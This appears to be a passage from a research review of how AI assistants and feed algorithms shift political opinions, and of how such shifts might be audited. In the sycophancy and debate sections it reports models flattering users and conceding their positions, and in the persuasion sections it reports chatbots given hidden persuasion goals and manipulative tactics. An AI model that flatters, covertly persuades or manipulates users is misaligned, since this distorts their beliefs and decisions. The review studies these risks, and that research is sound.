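The Princeton researchers used this four-answer design from 31 October to 3 November 2026, in the last days before the midterms. Their 160 participants lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and voting advice. One was whom to vote for in the Texas Senate race if the user cared most about the cost of living.

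Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer on the scale from −3 to +3 without being told whether memory was on. Using AI judges is less of a problem here than in a single measurement of slant. If a judge rates everything half a point too far toward the Democrats, the error cancels when the researchers subtract one setting from the other. An error that depends on the setting wouldn't cancel, and one could arise if an answer revealed to the judge that memory was on, for example by mentioning the user's job.

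The repeat audit after the election had 167 users. According to the CITP Blog, the results of both rounds are preliminary and the numbers may change.

| Result | Before the election | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Personalisation gap | 0.12 SD (p < 0.001) | 0.16 SD (p < 0.001) |
| Lean toward the user's own party | 0.10 SD (p < 0.05) | 0.08 SD (p = 0.07) |
| Voting-advice answers that recommended a candidate | 2 of 576 | 34 of 616 |
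| Average distance from neutral, all answers | 0.71 points | 0.66 points |
| Answers rated roughly neutral | 30% | 36% |

The first gap of 0.12 SD is about 0.1 points on the judges' seven-point scale. By the same conversion, the lean toward the user's party was about 0.08 points. Few readers would notice such a small difference in a single answer, and the audit didn't test whether it changes anyone's opinion. The lean was no longer statistically significant in the second round, but the two estimates are so close that the second is only weak evidence against the first.

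In the first round, the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone between answers with and without memory. They think the slant came from what the answers emphasised. An audit that only counted citations or searched for endorsements would probably have missed it.

The gap shows that memory changed the slant of answers, but the change could bring an answer closer to neutral. The blog's summary of the first round, that personalised answers contain more partisan slant, is therefore not quite what the gap measures. Answers to a set of news questions repeated in both rounds averaged −0.93 and −0.92, on the Democratic side of the scale. If memory moved a Republican's answer slightly toward the Republican side, the answer would become more balanced by the judges' standard, while an equal shift toward the Democratic side would make a Democrat's answer less balanced.

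That common lean of over 0.9 points is also about ten times the lean toward the user's party. It may not be bias, since an accurate account of a damaging news story could get a negative score. If it is bias, comparing answers with memory on and off can't detect it, because it appears in both settings.

The change in voting advice after the election also appeared both with memory on and with it off. Of the 34 answers that named a better-matching candidate, 17 came with memory on and 17 with it off, and most favoured Democrats. The average distance of voting-advice answers from neutral rose from 0.60 to 0.76 points, and the rise was, if anything, larger with memory off. The researchers detected the change by repeating the audit. From a single round, they could have learned only that memory made little difference to whether ChatGPT recommended anyone.

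Participants read every answer before sharing it and could hide any part, such as personal details. This safeguard seems necessary when researchers use people's own accounts, but it could bias the results. If participants hid the most personal passages, ChatGPT's answers would look less personalised than they were.

At the end of each session, participants asked ChatGPT what it could tell about them from past conversations. According to its answers, 41% of participants in the pre-election round and 50% in the post-election round had discussed politics, elections or government. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT will become better able to personalise political answers as people keep their accounts through several elections. Part of the rise might be due to differences in who took part in each round. Anyone who took part in both might also have had the first audit's questions in their history.

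### What kind of history changes the answers

Switching memory off removes everything in it at once, so the Princeton design can't show which part of someone's history changed the answers. The cause could be their politics, some other personal detail, or just a lot of extra text. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these possibilities in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*.

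The researchers, from MIT and Penn State, recruited 38 students at American colleges, of whom 17 were liberal, 10 moderate and 11 conservative. For two weeks, the students asked a chatbot on the study's website whatever they would normally ask an assistant. The chatbot ran on GPT 4.1 Mini and kept each student's messages in one continuous conversation. Each student sent an average of 90 messages, on many subjects including coursework, health, travel and relationships.

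The researchers then tested how these histories affected new answers from five models. They took ten posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all ten posters were. The researchers rewrote the posts so that any student could have sent them, and gave them to the models with no history, with a student's conversations, or with a short memory profile that a model had written from those conversations. GPT-4o judged whether each answer suggested that the user had done anything wrong. Its judgments matched the majority verdict of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

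The table shows how often each model found no fault with the user when it had no history, and how many percentage points each kind of history added.

| Model | No history | Student's conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

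In the first three models, a profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations, even though it contained less information, possibly because the researchers accompanied the profile with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the history itself. They couldn't test the companies' own memory features, which aren't available through the API, so a commercial product could have a larger or smaller effect than their profiles did.

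The increases come from a regression that lets the effect of history vary with gender and politics, so strictly they are estimates for the 8 of 38 participants who were neither men nor liberals. The researchers found no significant differences between groups, but with so few people they could easily have missed one. The results for Llama are weaker still, because it answered in gibberish for 38% of the students' conversations, and the researchers had to leave those out.

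The researchers also tried filling the history with unrelated, computer-generated conversations of the same length. These contained nothing about the student, but they still raised agreement by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. In MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain said that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content. Anyone who compared only memory on with memory off would wrongly attribute this effect to what the assistant knew about the user. Adding a third setting, with a stranger's memories of similar length, would help separate the effect of length from the effect of that knowledge.

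#### Political mirroring

The students themselves rated the political answers, which were short explanations of ten policy issues, including immigration, taxes and abortion. They scored how closely each answer matched their own views, from 1 (very dissimilar) to 4 (very similar). For each issue, they saw one answer written with their conversations as context and one without, in random order. Survey time was limited, so the researchers tested only Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini and didn't include memory profiles.

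On average, adding the conversations made no significant difference. The estimated change was +0.18 points for Claude (p = 0.44) and −0.04 for GPT 4.1 Mini (p = 0.78). The researchers also asked each model to guess the student's politics and asked the student how accurate the guess was. Claude's guess was at least somewhat accurate for 45% of students and GPT 4.1 Mini's for 71%. The better the guess, the more the conversations moved the model's answers toward the student's views. When the student called the guess very accurate, answers were about 0.4 points closer for Claude and 0.24 points closer for GPT 4.1 Mini than when the model declined to guess.

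This makes sense, since a model can't mirror views it has no information about. But the researchers didn't randomly assign how much information each model had. Students whose politics were easy to guess may have had more conventional views, which would also be easier to match in a 100-word explanation. The researchers report that students gave different ratings to the two answers in 48% of pairs. But with only one answer of each kind, they couldn't measure how often ratings differ between two answers of the same kind, so we can't tell how many of those differences came from the student's history.

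If the same pattern holds in ChatGPT, the Princeton average may reflect a larger effect on fewer people. If the whole lean of 0.10 SD came from the 41% of users who, according to ChatGPT, had discussed politics with it, their answers would have moved by about 0.24 SD on average. The Princeton researchers could test this by reporting the lean separately for users who had discussed politics with ChatGPT and those who had not.

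### A pass-or-fail test

A regulator would need a way to decide when a difference between two settings is large enough to act on. In *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, Cen and Shah (2021) proposed one for feeds that could also work for assistants. It enforces a *counterfactual regulation*, which requires an algorithm to behave similarly when given either of two inputs. One of their examples is that articles with medical advice about COVID-19 should be similar for left-leaning and right-leaning users. For an assistant, the regulation might require election answers to be similar with memory on and off.

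The test has three steps:

1. Collect m outputs under each input.
2. Choose a statistical model of the outputs, and estimate its parameters separately for each input. The parameter could be as simple as the share of answers that favour a carbon tax.
3. Fail the system if the two estimates are too far apart.

With estimates θ̂₁ and θ̂₂, the system fails if

(θ̂₁ − θ̂₂)ᵀ I(θ̂₁) (θ̂₁ − θ̂₂) ≥ (2/m) × χ²ᵣ(1 − ε)

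Here I is the *Fisher information*, which measures how precisely each output pins down the parameters. The number of parameters is r, and ε is the false-positive rate the auditor will accept. The last term is the cutoff that a chi-squared variable with r degrees of freedom exceeds with probability ε. With one parameter and a 5% false-positive rate, the cutoff is 3.84 and the rule becomes

(difference between the estimates)² × Fisher information ≥ (2/m) × 3.84

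The factor of 2/m comes from sampling error. An estimate based on m outputs has a variance of about 1/(m × I), and the difference between two such estimates has twice that variance. If the inputs have no real effect, the squared difference divided by its variance follows a chi-squared distribution, so it exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time.

Suppose 60% of an assistant's answers favour a carbon tax with memory on, and 50% with memory off. The Fisher information for a share p is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 1/0.24, or about 4.17, when p is 0.6. Multiplying this by the squared difference between the two shares, 0.01, gives 0.042. With 100 answers in each setting, the assistant passes because 0.042 is below the threshold of 0.077. With 200 answers in each setting, the threshold falls to 0.038, and an assistant with the same shares fails.

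#### From similar outputs to similar decisions

Cen and Shah designed the test to protect users' decisions without the auditor having to observe them. They call an algorithm *decision-robust* if nobody could tell with confidence, from users' decisions, which of the two inputs had produced the content they saw. The input can affect those decisions only through that content, so if no statistical test can distinguish the two sets of content, none can distinguish the decisions based on them.

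They describe the test as protecting the "most gullible user", a hypothetical person who is influenced as much as possible by everything they read. People who skim, distrust the source or have already made up their minds will respond less. So if the content wouldn't noticeably change the gullible user's decisions, it shouldn't noticeably change anyone else's. The proof assumes that there are many outputs and that they are independent of each other.

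*A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023) adapts the test to compare a user's feed with a baseline for the same user, such as a chronological feed. This is closer to the memory comparison. The two feeds are shuffled so that the auditor doesn't know which is which, and the platform fails if the difference is too large when weighted by the Fisher information from either feed. In the carbon tax example, using the memory-off share of 50% gives 0.040 instead of 0.042, so the verdicts stay the same.

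### What a pass does not prove

An assistant may pass only because the auditor collected too few answers. The table shows the smallest difference that would fail the test at the 5% level if the share with memory off is 50%.

| Answers in each setting | Smallest difference that fails |
|---|---|
| 20 | 31 percentage points |
| 100 | 14 |
| 200 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4.4 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because sampling error can make the observed difference smaller than the real one. If the true shares are 60% and 50%, the assistant will pass about 70% of the time with 100 answers in each setting, and about half the time with 200. With very large samples, however, an assistant could fail over a difference too small to matter. The auditor should decide beforehand how large a difference is acceptable, then collect enough answers to detect anything larger.

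For drift, the number of answers a user reads matters as much as the number the auditor collects. A pass based on 100 answers suggests that 100 answers wouldn't noticeably change the gullible user's decisions. For someone who reads 1,000 answers over a year, a difference of 10 percentage points would be well above the threshold at that sample size. The pass is then no longer reassuring, although the person's opinion may not shift.

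Consistent assistants also face a stricter test than variable ones. If the shares were 95% and 85% instead of 60% and 50%, the weighted difference would be 0.21, and the assistant would fail with only 100 answers in each setting. Cen and Shah consider this an advantage because a platform can pass more easily by showing everyone a wider range of content. A wider range of arguments would probably benefit an assistant's users too. But an assistant could also pass more easily by varying its conclusion randomly between answers, which wouldn't benefit users.

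The choice of statistical model limits what the test can detect. If the auditor records only whether each answer favours the tax, an assistant could pass while giving conservatives and liberals different reasons. As with comparisons of personas, it could also pass while pushing everyone toward its owner's view. In Cen and colleagues' method, the platform supplies the baseline algorithm. An AI company similarly decides how its assistant behaves with memory off, so an auditor would need another way to check whether that baseline is slanted.

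Testing more accounts makes a false positive more likely. If an auditor tests 20 accounts at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will fail even if memory has no effect. Cen and colleagues deal with this by lowering the false-positive rate for each account. A rate of 0.25% per account keeps the chance of any false positive across the 20 accounts at about 5%, but with 100 answers in each setting, the smallest difference that makes an account fail rises from 14 to 21 percentage points.

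A company could also behave well only while an auditor is watching. Huleihel and Refael (2024) make this criticism of one-off tests in *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* and propose monitoring feeds over a set period instead. Their method lets each item in a feed depend on the one before it, and requires the platform to give the auditor anonymised copies of both the filtered feeds and the reference feeds.

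They also think the most gullible user may be unrealistically gullible, which would cause too many false alarms and leave no room for people to change their opinions gradually. They would instead average the influence over many users. Averaging seems fairer to the company, but it could hide serious effects on a few people. If memory raised the share of answers favouring one side from 50% to 90% for 10 users out of 1,000 and had no effect on the rest, the average would rise by only 0.4 percentage points.

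## Single-session experiments on what assistants do to opinions

Experimenters can test how a slanted answer affects readers by randomly assigning them different texts and asking for their opinions immediately afterwards.

### Reading about history

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested how opinions are affected by a slant that nobody asked the AI for. Its 1,912 American participants read short accounts of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and of the 1968 student protests that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

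One group read summaries from Wikipedia. A second read summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers told to write as a historian and teacher, without favouring a side. Two more groups read GPT-4o summaries deliberately given a liberal or conservative framing. All the AI summaries were factually accurate, so any slant came from emphasis and wording. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

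| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Difference in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 | +0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

The default summaries moved opinion about half as far as the deliberately liberal ones. On a 100-point scale, the default shift would be about 2.5 points.

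This result is less secure than it looks. When Shu and colleagues split the readers into liberals, moderates and conservatives, the default summaries had no significant effect on any of the three groups. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further statistical test gave moderate evidence of no effect in each group. The liberal framing moved all three groups by about 0.2 points, while the conservative framing had a significant effect only on conservatives.

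Wikipedia has its own emphasis, so the comparison can't show which source was slanted. GPT-4o's default summaries of many similar events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, also tended to have a liberal framing, but the researchers tested only the first two events on readers.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

An assistant can also influence people by suggesting words for them to use as their own. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. People whose writing assistant favoured one side were twice as likely as unassisted writers to agree with that side in their paragraph. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

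Some of the same researchers published two more experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The participants hadn't asked for arguments, but the researchers had told the model which side to favour, so the results show what a slanted assistant could do rather than what current products do.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a first experiment in which 1,485 participants wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. One group wrote without help. A second saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all favouring the tests, and could accept them by pressing the tab key. A third read a list of the model's arguments before writing without help.

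On a five-point scale, people who had the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's side than people who wrote alone. That would be about 12 points on a 100-point scale, or almost five times the shift from GPT-4o's default history. The suggestions also had a larger effect than the list of arguments.

The roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggestions shifted too. This group selected itself, so its members may already have differed from the control group. But people who reject suggestions praising standardised tests seem more likely to dislike the tests than to like them, which would make the shift look smaller than it was.

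The second experiment dealt with this problem by measuring the opinions of its 1,097 participants weeks in advance. Each person wrote about one of four topics, this time with suggestions from GPT-4. According to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, the assistant leaned left on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and right on fracking and voting rights for people with felony convictions. Participants moved toward the assistant's position, while the control group didn't move. Because the assistant leaned in both political directions, a general drift to the left or right can't explain the result.

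Most participants who saw slanted suggestions called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and denied that it had influenced them. An audit that asked users whether their assistant had changed their views would have missed the effect. The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither step reduced the shift, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

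#### Why writing might matter

Interacting with a model may not persuade people more than reading does. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that messages designed to make people think through an issue by interacting with a model were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Messages tailored to the individual did no better.

One difference is that the autocomplete participants were stating a position as their own. Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the 2026 experiments, gave Dolan several possible explanations. People may have adjusted their opinion to match what they had written, or looked at their essay and inferred that they must believe it. The suggestions may also just have brought one side's arguments to mind. The experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these explanations, but the answer would matter for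 drift because it could affect how long the change lasts. An effect that depends on which arguments come to mind might disappear by the next day, while someone who has concluded that they support standardised testing may go on supporting it.

### Debates in which the chatbot moved more

Jiang, Guo and colleagues found that debating a chatbot doesn't necessarily change people's minds more than reading opposing views does. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, a study for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, they gave each participant one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether high schools should require community service. Some participants spent at least ten minutes debating GPT-4o, which was told to argue against their view. In one of these groups, GPT-4o also had participants' demographic details, personality traits and stated opinions. A control group read a statement opposing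 their view and could search the web.

The researchers measured how far each person's rating moved on a five-point scale, in either direction. The average was 0.75 points in the control group, 0.87 with the standard chatbot and 0.93 with the personalised one. Neither chatbot differed significantly from the written statement.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that human opinions "barely shifted", but ratings in every group moved by about three quarters of a point or more. Some of this movement was presumably noise, and some may have come from reading or hearing the other side. The experiment can't separate the two, since every group encountered opposing arguments. The researchers detected little additional movement from debating, but they had only 82 to 84 people in each group. The estimated extra movement from the standard chatbot was 0.12 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2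 to almost 0.5. An effect as large as the one from autocomplete would just about fit within that range.

The chatbot's position changed much more. After each debate, the researchers gave the model the conversation and asked it to rate its agreement on the same scale. The standard chatbot's rating moved by an average of 1.2 points, and the distance between person and chatbot shrank from 3.5 points to 1.7. Across both chatbot groups, the two sides moved closer in 133 of 166 debates. The chatbot moved more than the person in 89 of these, and the person moved more in 36.

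This looks like sycophancy, but the comparison is weak because the model in the control group had no conversation, so its rating couldn't change. A model playing an extreme role might also drift back toward the middle in a long conversation with someone who offers no arguments. It is also unclear whether personalisation made the chatbot give way more, as the researchers claim. The personalised version moved 0.29 points further on average, but a simple comparison of the two groups shows that this difference could be due to chance.

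If assistants do give way like this, an auditor who scores only the first answer will overestimate how much opposition a user meets. Seeing the assistant concede may also make the user more certain of a view without changing their rating of it.

### Chatbots instructed to persuade

Experiments with chatbots that openly argue for a side suggest how far one conversation can move people. In December 2025, *Nature* published election experiments by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues. More than 2,300 Americans rated their support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris out of 100 in late summer 2024, then spent about six minutes talking to a chatbot that supported one of them. Harris voters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points toward him, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Chatbots that supported the participant's own candidate had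 little effect, perhaps partly because committed supporters had little room to move up the scale.

The shift across all participants was a couple of points. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but was larger than one would expect from campaign advertising. The shift was larger among about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland.

According to a third-party summary of the *Nature* paper *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, about a third of the effect remained after more than a month. At that rate, a four-point shift would shrink to a little over one point.

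Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may not carry over to real politics. Knowing this could have made them warier, or encouraged them to report the change they thought the researchers wanted. The results from a month later are some evidence against the second possibility.

Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describe a much larger companion study of nearly 77,000 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Each tenfold increase in a model's computing power added about 1.6 percentage points to its persuasive effect. Most experiments on unrequested influence used GPT-4o or older models, so their results may not hold for current assistants.

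#### Measuring manipulation separately from its effects

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured whether answers used manipulative tactics separately from whether they changed people's minds, since either can happen without the other. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, tested their company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each person considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two health supplements.

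In both chatbot groups, the model had a hidden goal of moving people toward one option. The researchers told one version to use specific manipulative tactics and the other not to deceive people or invent misinformation. A control group read cards that also favoured one option. The table, calculated from the study's counts, shows how many of the people who started on the opposite side ended up on the side the chatbot or cards promoted.

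| Subject | Cards | Chatbot told not to deceive | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The cards were slanted too, so these differences show only what a chatbot adds to one-sided reading. The figures for health may be low partly because the health cards, which took the form of reviews from other users, were more persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues also suggest that Gemini's safeguards on health may have made it more repetitive and less engaging.

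In the policy conversations, another language model searched the chatbot's replies for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the other version. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people's policy opinions they shifted. Conversations in which the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to end with the person agreeing with it, while those in which it disparaged another group were more likely to. These are only correlations, and the researchers didn't correct them for the number of tests.

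Counting manipulative phrases is therefore a poor way to estimate how much an assistant changes people's opinions. The counts are also uncertain, because the judging model was 95% accurate on clear examples but its labels matched human raters' only 57% of the time on a set chosen to include difficult cases.

The same study gives another reason to be careful with simulated users. When language models played the participants, the judge found manipulative tactics in 64.5% and 22.3% of replies, more than twice the rates with real people. Some of that gap may have come from the chatbot's instructions, since the researchers could let it behave more aggressively when no real person would read its replies. In simulated conversations where the chatbot's only task was to help the user decide, the rate was 1.9%.

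People's actions changed less than their opinions. In the policy experiment, 39% of participants agreed to sign a petition in line with the chatbot's goal after talking to the chatbot told not to deceive, compared with 34% after reading the cards. About 15% donated part of their bonus after talking to that chatbot and about 12% after reading the cards, a difference that could be due to chance. Results also varied by country, especially between India and the other two, so an audit's findings in one country may not apply well to another.

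### Adding up, fading and levelling off

A 2.5-point shift could be the start of a large change over a year, or it could be nearly all the change that ever happens. AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias*, a press release about the history experiment, says its modest effects "could compound" for people who often ask chatbots for facts, but the experiment didn't test this.

Suppose someone reads a slanted answer about a carbon tax once a month, and the first answer moves them 2.5 points on a 100-point scale. The table shows their total shift right after each session under three invented rules. Under the first rule, every session adds 2.5 points and nothing fades. Under the second, every session adds 2.5 points, but only a third of the total survives until the next month. Under the third, nothing fades, but the answers can move this person no more than 5 points in total, and each session moves them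 half the remaining distance to that limit.

| Sessions | Adds up | Fades | Levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 15.0 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| 12 | 30.0 | 3.7 | 5.0 |

All three rules give the same result after one session, so no single-session experiment can distinguish them, however many people take part. A follow-up survey can measure fading but can't show what a second session would do. A second session might have less effect because the person has already heard the arguments, or more because repetition makes them familiar. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, a study of biased online content, reports increasingly large shifts with repeated exposure. In the debates run by Jiang and colleagues, however, both people and chatbots changed position less often as the debates went on. That could be an early sign that the effect levels off, or the people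 who kept debating past 20 messages may have been unusually stubborn.

### Who would see the slanted answer

In all these experiments, the researchers decided what people would read, write or talk about, whereas users of an assistant choose for themselves, and many will never ask about the Seattle General Strike. If one user in 20 asks a question that gets a slanted answer, and the answer moves each of them 2.5 points, the average shift across all users is about 0.13 points. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the concern that a biased model with many users could sway a whole population's position on a policy. Whether it could depends on the size of the effect and on how many people use the model for that subject.

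People who ask an assistant about an issue on their own may also respond differently from the people an experimenter recruits. Someone who looks up a strike because they are about to join it probably already has firm views on strikes. Someone who asks for an explanation of a carbon tax because they are undecided may be easier to persuade than the average participant. The average effect measured in an experiment could therefore be too high or too low for the people who would see the answer in ordinary use.

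Experiments also limit what people can do after an assistant answers them. Google DeepMind's researchers invented the organisations in their policy experiment, so they barred participants from leaving the browser window to look them up. Outside an experiment, a person who doubts an answer can check it elsewhere or ask a friend, though people who haven't noticed a slant have little reason to.

Researchers could offer participants a list of subjects, record which ones they would ask about, and then randomly assign each person a slanted or balanced answer on one of the subjects, whether or not that person had chosen it. Comparing the effect on people who had chosen the subject with the effect on those who hadn't would show whether the usual average effect is a good guide to ordinary use. Researchers would still need records of real conversations to find out how often people choose each subject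 outside an experiment.

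## Experiments that switch a feed algorithm on or off

Researchers have changed the feeds of real social media users to find out how weeks of slanted content affect opinions. In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) offered both an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from followed accounts. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid people to use one feed or the other for seven weeks.

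### Seven weeks on X

The researchers worked without X's cooperation. Through the polling company YouGov, they recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, and 4,965 of them completed surveys both before and after the seven weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the algorithmic or the chronological feed. Before the experiment, 76% had the algorithmic feed, which was X's default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The random assignment therefore created two experiments. One switched the algorithm on for some of the 1,206 people who had been without it, and the other switched it off for some of the 3,759 people who had been using it.

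| Result after seven weeks | Stayed on chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed on algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Thought investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
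| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

All the differences between the first two columns of figures are statistically significant at the 5% level, and none of those between the last two are. Switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved an index of all the questions about policy and current news by 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. The shift seemed to come from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to compare these groups reliably.

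Neither switch had a significant effect on partisanship or *affective polarisation* (how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other). An auditor who asked only about party loyalty would have missed the shift.

Switching the algorithm off moved the attitude index by 0.02 SD, and not toward liberal positions. This estimate is fairly precise because the group was three times as large. Its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06, so a full reversal of the 0.12 SD shift is very unlikely.

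### Why switching it off changed so little

A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds for several hundred participants. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while the liberal share was only slightly higher in the algorithmic feed (33.0% versus 32.0%). The algorithmic feed also had more posts by political activists (27.3% versus 21.5%) and fewer by news organisations (11.3% versus 26.7%). Morosini and colleagues found a similar increase in right-leaning posts shown to simulated users on X in late 2024.

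People who switched the algorithm on also began following more conservative activists, but the number of liberal accounts or news outlets they followed did not increase. Gauthier and colleagues then looked at these people's chronological feeds, which show only followed accounts. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. There was no such difference before the experiment.

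Long-time users of the algorithm had already found accounts through it and kept following them after switching it off, which could explain the asymmetry. Their feeds then showed more posts from both liberal and conservative news outlets, but the share of conservative content did not change significantly.

Other evidence suggests that following different accounts can change opinions. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), researchers gave young American adults incentives to follow progressive-minded video creators, and their policy attitudes moved left. A comparison group received similar encouragement to follow non-political creators, which helps separate the effect of the political content from that of using social media more.

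But Gauthier and colleagues didn't randomly assign which accounts people followed, so followed accounts may not be the main reason the shift lasted. People might have just kept their new opinions. The two starting groups also differed, with users of the chronological feed more likely to have a degree and to use X for serious news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on characteristics like these, but they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, said in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) that the team hadn't expected the effects to be so one-directional. An experiment to test whether followed accounts explain why the shift lasted would therefore be worth running.

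### What removing a system can measure

Taking a system away from half of its long-time users measures how much of its effect wears off:

difference after removal = induced shift × share of the shift that has faded

Suppose an assistant raised its users' support for a carbon tax by 4 points during their first two months, and the shift then stayed constant. A year later, an auditor takes the assistant away from half of them for seven weeks. If a tenth of the shift fades in that time, the two groups will differ by 0.4 points. If the final ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points, the auditor would need about 9,800 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With a smaller sample, the auditor would probably report no effect, even though the assistant had raised support by 4 points in both groups.

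A result of zero could also mean that the assistant never changed anyone's opinions or preferences. To distinguish between these possibilities, the auditor needs to give the assistant to people who haven't used it before. The X experiment came close to this, but the algorithmic feed was the default, so many people on the chronological feed had probably used the algorithmic one before. If earlier use had already changed some of their views, the experiment would have understated the algorithm's total effect.

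In the table above, people who switched the algorithm on ended up with views on policy priorities, Trump and Zelensky close to those of people who had used it all along. This is another hint that the algorithm had already shifted long-time users' views, though the resemblance could also reflect differences in who chose each feed.

### Meta's experiments in 2020

Academics working with Meta ran larger experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. One replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for three months. As Gauthier and colleagues summarise it, this substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their engagement, but had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes.

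Related experiments produced similar results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that cutting content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users had no measurable effect on eight attitude measures. Another study from the same project, published in July 2026, removed posts by sources that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading falsehoods. According to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), half of the nearly 16,000 participants had these posts removed for three months, and none of the ten outcomes on each platform changed. But this removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day.

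If algorithms mainly influence people early on, Meta's null result doesn't contradict the result on X. The Meta experiment switched the algorithm off for existing users, and so did the part of the X experiment that found no effect. Differences between the platforms may also explain the different results. The studies don't conflict on affective polarisation, since neither found an effect.

Cunningham (2023) calculated that three of the Meta experiments could rule out effects on affective polarisation larger than about 0.03 SD. That is small for one person, but the experiments changed only part of what each participant saw, for about six weeks before the average survey response, and did not change their friends' feeds. He roughly estimates that social media's total effect could be 10 or 20 times as large as the effect these experiments would measure. He still doubts that social media caused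 most of America's polarisation, partly because polarisation had been rising for 20 years before social media existed.

Experiments on individual users also can't capture changes in what everyone posts. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that a ranking algorithm can encourage people to write different kinds of posts, which then reach users of both feeds. Participants can also switch to other platforms. Fortune (2023) reported that people without Meta's algorithm spent much less time on Facebook or Instagram and more on sites such as TikTok and YouTube, which have their own algorithms.

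#### The dispute over emergency changes

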